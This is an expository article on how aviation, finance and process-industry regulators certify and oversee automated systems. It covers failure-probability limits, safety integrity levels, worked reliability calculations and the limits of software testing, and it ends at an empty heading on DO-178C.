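# Certification, operator oversight and liability for automated systems in aviation, finance and industrial control

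## How the three sectors came to regulate automation

An automated system is equipment or software that acts on an aircraft, a market or an industrial plant without a person commanding each action. Examples include an autopilot that holds an airliner on its approach to a runway, a program that splits a pension fund's order into thousands of small trades, and a controller that shuts a valve when a chemical vessel overheats. Governments permit all of these, subject to conditions on certification, operator oversight and liability.

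Certification is a formal finding, before use, that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. Operator oversight means the rules on who must watch the system while it runs, and what training, information and power to intervene they must have. The operator is the pilot, trader or control-room worker who watches the system, and the operating company is the airline, broker or plant owner that person works for. Liability determines who pays, or faces punishment, when the system does harm. All three apply to a family car with cruise control. In Europe an authority approves the model before dealers may sell it, traffic law requires a licensed driver to watch the road while cruise control holds the speed, and after a collision insurers and courts decide whether the driver or the manufacturer pays.

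Regulators can certify a product, a person or a company, and the US government began certifying aircraft designs and licensing pilots eight days apart in 1927. On 29 March it issued Aircraft Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster, a small biplane, according to FAA (2012), a short history by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A type certificate approves a design, and the maker may then build copies of it. On 6 April the government issued Pilot License No. 1 to William P. MacCracken Jr, the lawyer who ran the new regulator, after Orville Wright declined it. Airlines need a separate operating certificate, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*.

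Certification of an automated system does not by itself permit an operator to use it. In 1969 the Vickers VC10 airliner was certified for automatic approaches in poor visibility, yet its owner, the British airline BOAC, could not use the equipment in that weather. According to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*, the airline had to gather evidence from landings in ordinary service and submit it to the Board of Trade, a government department. The Board's permission would cover only suitably equipped aircraft with suitably trained pilots.

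### The regulators

| Sector | Regulator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), US | Certifies aircraft designs, pilots and airlines |
| Aviation | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Certifies aircraft designs for the EU and drafts its aviation safety rules |
| Finance | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), US | Oversees share markets, exchanges and brokers |
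| Finance | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), US | Oversees futures and most other derivatives |
| Finance | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), UK | Supervises the conduct of financial firms and markets |
| Finance | European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Coordinates the EU's national market supervisors and drafts technical standards |
| Finance | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Examine US banks, including the quantitative models banks rely on |
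| Industrial control | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US), Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | License nuclear plants and inspect them |
| Industrial control | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (US), Health and Safety Executive (UK) | Enforce workplace safety law, including the law on hazardous plants |

These bodies have differing aims. *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison of British regulators, describes the nuclear regulator's mission as protecting society by securing safe operations, whereas the FCA has to protect customers, promote competition between providers and keep the whole system stable. For the FCA, a trading rule that made markets safer by driving out half the traders would therefore be a partial failure.

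### Aviation

American aviation law began at the industry's request. Industry leaders believed that the aeroplane would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, and Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. The first regulations followed on 31 December. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, owners had to license and number every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, pilots of those aircraft and mechanics who repaired them had to hold licences, and anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine. Those who applied on time could continue operating until July 1927 while inspectors processed the applications.

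For a generation, the technical rules specified what designers had to build. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* cites an early code that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain jamming. This approach worked while aircraft systems were simple and mostly self-contained, so that the failure of one seldom affected another. It stopped working with automatic landing in the early 1960s. The equipment had to follow radio beams to the runway, raise the nose at the right moment (the flare) and touch down, in fog too thick for a pilot to take over by eye if something failed. It had too many connections for a list of approved parts to do much to guarantee safety. The authorities therefore stated the level of safety they expected and left the designer to prove, by analysis and test, that no single failure or combination of failures would breach it.

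Britain was the first to set requirements for automatic landing. The Air Registration Board, then the country's airworthiness authority, produced a paper on automatic flare and landing dated November 1961, according to the bibliography of Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*. The board allowed at most one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. To meet this limit on the VC10, the manufacturer Elliott Brothers installed two autopilots, each with its own monitoring. If the monitoring detected a discrepancy in one, that autopilot would disconnect and the other would take control. In practice, Lumsden reports, the second autopilot was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover disconnected it as well. The disconnection rate never became low enough for landing in the thickest fog, and British Airways abandoned the system in 1973, partly because its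 long-haul routes seldom needed it.

The board and the airlines introduced automatic landing in stages. The government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit at Bedford had developed the underlying system, and by December 1962 it had made over 10,000 safe landings, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. In Hansard (1964), the same minister described plans for passenger flights with automatic landing from 1967, at first only in adequate visibility, and for blind landing by 1969. Part of the system, the automatic flare, came into use early. The trade-journal column *Ear-to-ground* (1965) reports that the board approved it on the Hawker Siddeley Trident on 3 June 1965, and that eighty passengers landed with it at Heathrow a week later. The rest took longer. In *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), the head of the Bedford unit described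 Tridents and VC10s still making automatic landings in good visibility to build up experience, with a safety target that nobody had yet met.

The written rules deliberately lagged behind this practice. Mayes explained in *Autolanding and Safety* that the blind-landing requirements were not in the British airworthiness code because they were still technical notes and working drafts. He attributed this to the board's "reluctance to become bureaucratic" about so new an operation. The pattern may be general. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), CDEI, a British government unit, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace and nuclear safety and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a regime to mature. Certificates came almost at once in 1927, but that is compatible with this finding if one distinguishes the first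 certificate from a settled method of earning it.

The next large step was fly-by-wire, in which a computer reads the pilot's stick and sends electrical commands to the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Conventional aircraft use rods and cables instead. According to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Concorde had an analogue version with a mechanical back-up. Airbus then used digital computers on the A310 for secondary surfaces such as flaps, where the crew could cope with losing the function. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, the computers controlled nearly everything and had to remain available in all circumstances. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel. If the two disagree significantly, the computer cuts itself off and another, already running in standby, takes over.

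US rules had not anticipated an aircraft like the A320. When an aircraft has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA can write extra requirements, called special conditions, to provide the level of safety that the ordinary rules would give. *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's* (1987) reports about 25 of them for the A320. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988), one commenter wanted an independent mechanical back-up for the whole system. The FAA refused, citing fly-by-wire's record in military aircraft and the space shuttle, and the mechanical controls that the A320 kept for its rudder and tailplane trim. The appeal to fly-by-wire's record was reasoning by analogy, since the shuttle has little in common with a short-haul airliner, but the mechanical controls did give the crew a way to fly the aircraft during a short interruption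 of the fly-by-wire system.

### Finance

The FAA published its proposals for the A320 on 19 October 1987. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and built its powers around disclosure and registration. Brokers and exchanges register, keep records and submit to inspection. The rules were not written for machines, and program trading, in which an institution uses computers to send orders for a whole basket of shares at once, began under them in the 1980s without any approval of its own. One use of program trading was portfolio insurance, in which a fund followed a formula for selling stock-index futures as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, this selling pushed futures below the value of the shares they tracked. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares,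 which lowered share prices and triggered more selling under the formula.

A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that a few institutions following such formulas had supplied much of the selling pressure. Economists still dispute how much the formulas mattered, since prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used them. Exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which pause trading after a set fall, and in 1989 the SEC asked exchanges to voluntarily have their own computer systems reviewed. These remedies did not regulate the trading programs themselves.

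Over the next two decades, trading moved from exchange floors to electronic venues that matched orders without a human intermediary. The SEC adopted rules for these venues in 1998, and brokers began letting fast-trading clients use the brokers' own direct access to the market. By the flash crash of May 2010, computers generated most orders in American shares, and brokers were still legally responsible for controlling those orders.

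### Industrial control

Plant automation developed alongside the trip, a protective device that shuts a process down. In the classic form, a pressure switch opens, an electrical relay loses its current, and a spring drives a valve to the safe position. A power cut has the same effect, so the most common failure is harmless, and an engineer can trace the whole logic on a wiring diagram. Programmable controllers, which American car makers adopted from the late 1960s to replace racks of relays, put that logic into software. Technicians could now change it without rewiring, but it became much harder to list every way it might fail. In 1987 the Health and Safety Executive issued guidance on programmable electronics in safety-related uses.

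The law on hazardous plants came from accidents in which computers played little part. In June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, and the explosion killed 28 people. In July 1976 a runaway reaction near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin over the neighbouring towns. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which required owners of hazardous plants to be able to prove to the authorities that they had identified the major dangers and taken suitable measures. In December 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, released methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people while several of its protective systems were out of use. In 1992 the American workplace regulator adopted its process-safety standard, which requires owners to analyse the hazards of the process and keep its safeguards in working order.

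### Approving the design or supervising the firm

These histories led the sectors to regulate different things. In aviation, an authority must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry paying passengers. Financial regulators mostly authorise the firm and then supervise its controls, so a broker may run a trading program the day after writing it without showing it to the SEC, provided that the broker's own checks satisfy the rules. In the process industries, the plant owner must show that the hazards of a particular site are under control, whatever equipment is used to control them.

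These differences come largely from what is being regulated. An aircraft design stays fixed for years and is used for hundreds of identical aircraft, so one thorough examination covers them all. A trading program may change weekly and is worth money only while competitors cannot see it. A refinery is more or less unique, and its owner knows it better than any inspector will. Each sector has exceptions. Aviation regulators also supervise airlines, bank supervisors approve some of the models that banks use to calculate their capital, and nuclear regulators license a reactor before it starts. The US nuclear regulator also licenses each control-room operator, and has done so since before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

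### Whether rules follow disasters

Circuit breakers and the Seveso Directive were introduced in response to disasters, but no automatic landing had killed an airline passenger when the board wrote its requirements for automatic landing. Those requirements were on paper in 1961, more than three years before the first passengers landed under the automatic flare.

In October 1965 a British European Airways Vanguard airliner crashed at London Airport, killing 36 people. The crash created demand for automatic landing, but the certification regime held back its introduction. Within days the airline's chairman told reporters that the £50,000 Autoland device would make such accidents almost impossible, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Device To Prevent Landing Mishaps*. The same report says that regulations set compensation for the victims' relatives at £3,000 each. The following week a member of Parliament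 asked whether the government would require blind-landing equipment on the Vanguard. The minister replied that a completely automatic system needed further research before anyone would certificate it for civil use, and that the Trident's equipment worked only within set limits of visibility (Hansard, 1965).

Some cases fit the saying less well than they seem to. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law eight weeks after the Flixborough plant exploded, but the bill was already before Parliament at the time. The SEC proposed its rule on brokers' market-access controls in January 2010, four months before the flash crash, and adopted it six months after the crash. Engineers also had methods ready before legislators wanted them. Tait's bibliography lists a 1966 British study of automatic protection for nuclear reactors, a 1968 paper on assessing alarm and shutdown systems in chemical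 plants and a 1971 paper on quantitative hazard analysis, all of which predate Flixborough. In the process industries, the disasters mainly supplied the political will to make such work compulsory.

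## Setting how often a system may fail

Every component fails eventually, so a regulator has to decide how often each kind of failure may happen, based on its consequences. A reading light may fail far more often than the controls that raise and lower an aircraft's nose. Aviation and the process industries both express the limit as a probability, but aviation regulators publish the figures, while plant owners mostly choose their own. Finance has mostly not used failure probabilities.

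### Severity classes in aviation

For large airliners, the main American rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, and Europe has a closely matching one. The designer starts by listing the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then works out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Engineers call each effect on the aircraft and its occupants a failure condition. Even complicated equipment can have few failure conditions. A system that detects windshear (a sudden change in the wind) ahead of the aircraft has elaborate software, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading the crew or giving no warning.

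The designer then assigns each failure condition to a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, gives the limits below.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | May happen to every aircraft of the type |
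| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times in the life of the whole type |
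| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Should never happen to any aircraft of the type |

The rule uses only words, such as "remote" for major conditions and "extremely improbable" for catastrophic ones. The guidance adds numerical limits, but data on component failures are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition and up to twice the limit for a major one. Minor conditions need no calculation.

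The limits are averages over a typical flight, and averaging could understate a risk that exists for only part of it. If a fault matters only during landing, averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times less likely. Under the guidance, the designer therefore calculates the probability for the landing alone and treats the flight as one hour long.

Moving a failure condition from hazardous to major loosens its limit a hundredfold, so the choice of class can matter more than any later calculation. The boundaries between classes are not sharp. The FAA's proposed rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2022), suggested that the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class should mean one. Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. The final rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), dropped the definition and still lets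 applicants draw the line differently according to the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

The designer may also classify a failure as less severe if the crew can recognise it and correct it without exceptional skill. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on pilot error, so the judgement that pilots will cope has no probability attached, yet it can raise the permitted failure rate by a factor of a hundred. Boeing relied on such a judgement when it classified MCAS, the 737 MAX software examined in a later section.

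### Where one in a billion comes from

For years the FAA assessed aircraft systems mainly by the effects of single faults. In 1970 it revised section 25.1309 to also cover combinations of faults, because systems had become more complex and more critical to safety. Engineers then needed a way to decide which combinations were too unlikely to worry about. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) provided two probability thresholds, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and stressed that they should supplement the judgement of the agency's pilots and engineers.

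The numbers were British and date from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, according to the historical appendix to the FAA's current guidance. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours.

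During the certification, it proved onerous to add up the probabilities of every hazard and show that the total stayed below that figure. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The Air Registration Board's limit for automatic landing, described in the previous section, was also one fatal accident in ten million, but per landing rather than per hour as for Concorde. The FAA's history credits only Concorde for the one-in-a-billion limit. The automatic-landing limit could plausibly have had some influence, since British regulators were working on both in the same decade, but it did not involve dividing one in ten million by 100, which is how the one-in-a-billion limit was reached.

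The accident rate and the share due to systems were rough estimates from experience, but the third input, the figure of 100 failure conditions, was chosen for administrative convenience. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet, so engineers can fairly say that they do not expect it. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet could expect nine catastrophic accidents. A type with 300 such conditions would still comply, although its fleet could expect 27.

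The FAA replies that the values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them, together with the non-numerical requirements, have proved acceptably safe in service. This reasonably defends the requirements as a whole, but it gives no particular support to the figure of one in a billion. The defence also rests on experience with conventional airliners, and the figure is now spreading to other aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which repeats the derivation through 100 failure conditions in "a typical large aircraft", reports that EASA plans to apply the figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas. These aircraft do not yet have a comparable service record.

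### Single failures and hidden failures

No single component is reliable enough to fail only once in a billion hours, so designers combine independent systems, whose failure probabilities multiply. If two such systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. This works only if the crew learns of the first failure quickly. If a backup fails silently, the aircraft may fly for months with only one working system, even though the reliability estimate was based on two.

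In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve of a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then occurred, and the two faults together deployed the reverser in flight, killing all 223 people on board. In 2022 the FAA cited the accident as evidence that its rules still did not adequately control hidden failures.

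The final rule, published in August 2024, added a ban on catastrophic single failures to the general rule in section 25.1309. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable and must also not result from any single failure, whatever its probability. The 1982 guidance had said only that the FAA would not usually accept such a failure as extremely improbable. The FAA still makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, but an applicant may not use probability to show this. The rule also added the hazardous class, which Europe already had. The 1982 scheme had put everything between a nuisance and a catastrophe in one broad category.

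For hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the designer must now eliminate them where practical and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum. An exemption applies if the system would meet its probability limits even with the hidden failure already present. Stricter conditions apply where just two failures would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must then show that:

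- further protection would be impractical;
- once the hidden failure is present, the chance of the remaining failures is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

These caps apply in addition to the limit of one in a billion. In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 per million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present reaches 0.004 just before each check. It leads to catastrophe only in combination with another failure, which occurs once in ten million hours. Over a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of both is one in a billion, or 0.4 in a billion per hour. The design meets the overall limit, but the 0.004 chance of a hidden failure is four times the cap. Checking every 250 hours would bring it down to the cap.

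Another pair in the same example fails for the opposite reason. The hidden failure has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being present, but its partner occurs once in 50,000 hours. The product is again tiny, but if an aircraft did have the hidden fault, a single, fairly ordinary failure would lead to disaster. The caps stop a designer from using a very low estimate of one protection's failure rate to make up for a weak protection elsewhere, and they limit the damage if that estimate is wrong.

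An advisory working group recommended consistent requirements in 2010, EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed with its own rule four and a half years later. The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 cap to every significant hidden failure that designers could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even a failure that could do harm only in combination with three or four others. The FAA then moved the general cap into guidance and kept it in the rule only for pairs of failures. It expected the rule to add little or no cost because American manufacturers already had to meet European requirements. The rule also requires maintenance programmes to include any inspections needed to find hidden failures.

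The new rule is more permissive about thrust reversers in one respect. The old text required applicants to show that the aircraft would remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. They may now show instead that deployment is extremely improbable, an approach the FAA had already accepted for many designs case by case. The firm Air Tech Consulting opposed this in its comments on the proposal, citing what it said were three recent in-flight deployments. The FAA replied that all three were component failures or false indications, and that no reverser had deployed. In June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a reverser did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The aircraft's manufacturer had demonstrated control in some flight conditions and relied on a reliability analysis for the others, so the incident does not clearly count for or against the new option.

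### Trips and safety integrity levels

An industrial plant usually has a trip for its worst hazards. The modern form is a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, that brings the plant to a safe state. A trip may go years without being needed, so almost all of its dangerous faults are hidden. Engineers therefore rate it by its probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that it will fail when needed, rather than by failures per hour.

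The international standards for these systems, IEC 61508 and its process-industry companion IEC 61511, sort the requirement into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
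| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A SIL applies to the whole protective function, from sensor to valve. A manufacturer may sell a pressure transmitter as suitable for SIL 2, but the function also needs a valve that closes, and valves often contribute most of the failures. The standards also set requirements for design and spare channels, which must be met even if the calculated chance of failure is low enough. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standards set separate bands in failures per hour. The strictest band runs from one failure in 100 million hours down to one in a billion, which is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

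The probability of failure on demand depends on how often faults occur and how long they remain. Suppose that dangerous faults which the system cannot detect for itself arise at a rate λ per hour, and that technicians test the trip every T hours. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between tests, so on average it remains for half the interval. The fraction of time for which the trip is out of action is therefore approximately:

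average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

The approximation holds when λ × T is small. It also assumes that each test finds every fault, repair is immediate and the technicians leave the trip working. The FAA's example used λ × T, the probability at the end of the interval, which is twice as strict as using the average.

The required SIL depends on how much risk the owner will accept. The American process-safety standard sets no limit on that risk. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death of about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for an individual, and one in a thousand a year as roughly the most that a worker should bear. Between those levels, owners must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Owners use such figures to set a target for each hazard on a site, dividing the total risk among the hazards in much the same way as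 the division by 100 for aircraft.

### A worked example

Suppose that the cooling of a chemical reactor fails 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and the pressure begins to rise. An alarm sounds, but the operators miss it one time in 10. A relief valve should then open, but fails to do so one time in 100. The owner's target is at most one rupture in a million years. Layers of protection analysis, the usual method for such cases, multiplies these figures together:

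0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 ruptures a year

This is one rupture in 5,000 years, which is 200 times the tolerable rate. A trip must reduce the rate by a factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005. That falls in the SIL 2 band.

Suppose next that the trip develops 2 dangerous undetected faults per million hours. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours:

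0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

The trip fails the requirement, even though 0.0088 is within the SIL 2 band. A purchaser who specified only "a SIL 2 trip" would have got one that was not good enough. With half-yearly tests, the figure falls to 0.0044 and the same equipment passes.

The result depends heavily on how much credit the analyst gives the operators. With no credit, the trip may fail only 0.0005 of the time, which is SIL 3, and this equipment would need a test every 500 hours, or about every three weeks. The later section on control rooms covers whether operators really respond to nine alarms in ten. Plant engineers estimate human error and limit the benefit to a factor of ten, whereas the FAA, oddly, declines to estimate pilot error but can accept pilot action as a reason for a class that is a hundred times more lenient.

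The other inputs are no more certain. If the cooling failed every two and a half years instead of every five, the trip's probability of failure on demand could be no higher than 0.0025, and half-yearly tests would no longer suffice. A new plant has no operating record to show which rate is right. Analysts often take round values such as 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 from published tables. This is sensible when nothing better exists, but the result is then no more specific to the plant than the tables are.

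Aviation has this problem even with its large fleets. The FAA's guidance lists probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, it gives both 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million flights, from a later study. These differ by a factor of 2,500, so a warning system that just missed its target with the higher figure would pass easily with the lower one.

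Failure rates are harder to estimate for new technology, because it has no service history. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two of them did so within nine days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, later recommended training FAA engineers to ensure that applicants justify the assumptions and data behind such analyses. The FAA says its 2024 rule and guidance address this recommendation, among others. When nobody can validate a critical assumption, the guidance calls for extra margin in the design or the analysis, or for proof that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

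### When failures are not independent

Better data would not rescue a calculation that multiplies the wrong things. Multiplying probabilities is valid only if one failure makes the other no more likely. In the reactor example, suppose that the alarm and the trip take their reading from the same pressure sensor, and that the sensor accounts for half of the trip's faults. With half-yearly tests it is out of action 0.0022 of the time. While it is, the operators hear no alarm and the trip does not act, so only the relief valve is left:

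0.2 × 0.01 × 0.0022 = 0.0000044 ruptures a year

This path alone exceeds the target by a factor of more than four, although the plant met the target in the original calculation. The only change is the wiring, and all the failure rates are the same as before.

Duplicating equipment raises a similar difficulty. To reach the SIL 3 figure of 0.0005, the owner might install two complete trips, either of which can shut the reactor down. With yearly tests, and if their faults are independent, the chance that both are out of action averages about 0.0001, well within the target. But identical trips share a design, a supplier, a maintenance crew and often the same dirty process fluid. If 10 per cent of the faults disable both at once, the figure rises to about 0.00096 and the pair misses the target. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from shared faults, which a third identical trip would hardly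 reduce, though a different type of sensor or valve might. Engineers have to estimate the 10 per cent as well, usually from a checklist about how well separated the channels are.

The designers of the VC10's automatic landing system duplicated the autopilot, which Lumsden explains brought the reliability required of each one down to a practical level. If the two were fully independent, each could fail about once in 3,000 landings and the pair would still meet a limit of one in ten million. The designers kept the autopilots electrically separate so that a common fault would not disable both, but this did not protect against the jolt of the changeover from one to the other.

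People can also defeat separation. In May 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar and left the same rubber seals out of each. All three engines lost their oil in flight, and the crew landed at Miami on the one engine they managed to restart. Three independent engine failures on one flight would have been extremely unlikely, but these all came from one mistaken belief about a part, which was a much more likely error.

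The FAA addresses linked failures mainly by defining a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. A fault that disables two channels together therefore counts as one failure and must not be catastrophic. Applicants have to look for such links by examining what equipment sits close together, what outside events such as a tyre burst or a bird strike could damage at once, and what errors in design or maintenance could affect several channels. The definition rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but engineers can only examine the links that occur to them.

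### Why finance limits money and orders

Even in aviation, regulators don't use probability limits where nobody can calculate the probabilities. The FAA exempted jammed flight controls from these limits because estimating the probability of a jam is impractical. The designer must instead assume that a jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land. Failure probabilities are also hard to calculate for trading programs. Firms rewrite the programs constantly, and one that has worked for months may fail when other traders change what they do, so its past failure rate is a poor guide to its future one.

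Unlike the damage from a crash, a trading loss also builds up order by order, so a broker can stop it partway. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second worth $10,000 each, it places $10 million of orders every second. A check that blocks further orders at $5 million stops it after half a second, whatever the fault was and however often such faults occur. Blocking orders is also usually safe for the firm, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Regulators therefore require limits on the size, price and total value of orders, which a later section describes.

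This approach avoids invented failure rates, but the check is itself an automated system that can fail. Neither the American rule on brokers' market access nor its European counterpart sets how often it may do so. A cap on one firm's exposure also does little to protect everyone else if many firms sell at the same time while staying within their own limits.

Where financial regulators do use probabilities, they choose ones they can check. Under rules that the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, agreed in 1996, a bank could use its own model to estimate the trading loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors compared the estimate with the results of the last 250 trading days. If the model was sound, losses would exceed the estimate on two or three of those days. If they did so on ten or more, supervisors presumed the model was wrong and raised the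 bank's capital requirement. A year of trading is enough to expose a bad model of this kind, whereas a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion flight hours.

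## Producing evidence before approval

Before approval, the applicant has to show that the system meets its target. For a valve or a relay, engineers can use failure records from thousands of similar parts, which wear out, corrode and break at fairly steady rates. Software does not degrade like this; a programming fault is present in every copy from the first day and does no harm until the aircraft or plant supplies the inputs that expose it. Those inputs arrive more or less at random, so a program in service still has a failure rate, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, but that rate is hard to measure.

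### How long a test would have to be

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the applicant needs a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

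T ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

One unit would have to run for about 342,000 years, or a thousand units in parallel for 342 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, provided the engineers leave the fault in. Correcting it creates a new program, so they must restart the count.

Testing can demonstrate looser targets. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule that a system must complete about 3N hours or demands without failing to give 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in N, and about 4.6N for 99 per cent. The reactor trip in the previous section was allowed to fail at most once in 200 demands, so 600 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure for its software with 95 per cent confidence.

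The test must also resemble actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must follow the same distribution as in future use and that testers must detect every failure. Some critical software, for instance, has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records would seldom include that combination, so a customer whose plant occasionally produced it would see failures that the software's long, failure-free history did not show. In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS satellite signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

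*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how strongly an observer should believe in a program's reliability after watching it run without failure. An observer who started with no opinion and saw a thousand hours without failure should expect only an even chance of another thousand, and the same proportion holds for a run of any length. Anyone who claims even odds of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must, in effect, have believed it before the test began. Nearly all the confidence in a very reliable program therefore has to come from something other than watching it run.

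### Attempts to shorten the test

One shortcut is to test a program, correct each fault as it appears, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 corrections. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

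The delay arises because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting a fault may also introduce a new one, but most of the models used for such extrapolation assume that it does not.

Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive input infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could meet the same target in about 16 months if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

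The other shortcut applies the redundancy used in hardware to software. Separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. Suppose each version fails independently once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. Two versions will then fail together about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about one in 100.

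In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for all of them to handle. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using multiple versions improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests. An applicant can't easily establish how much less. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

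### What DO-178C requires

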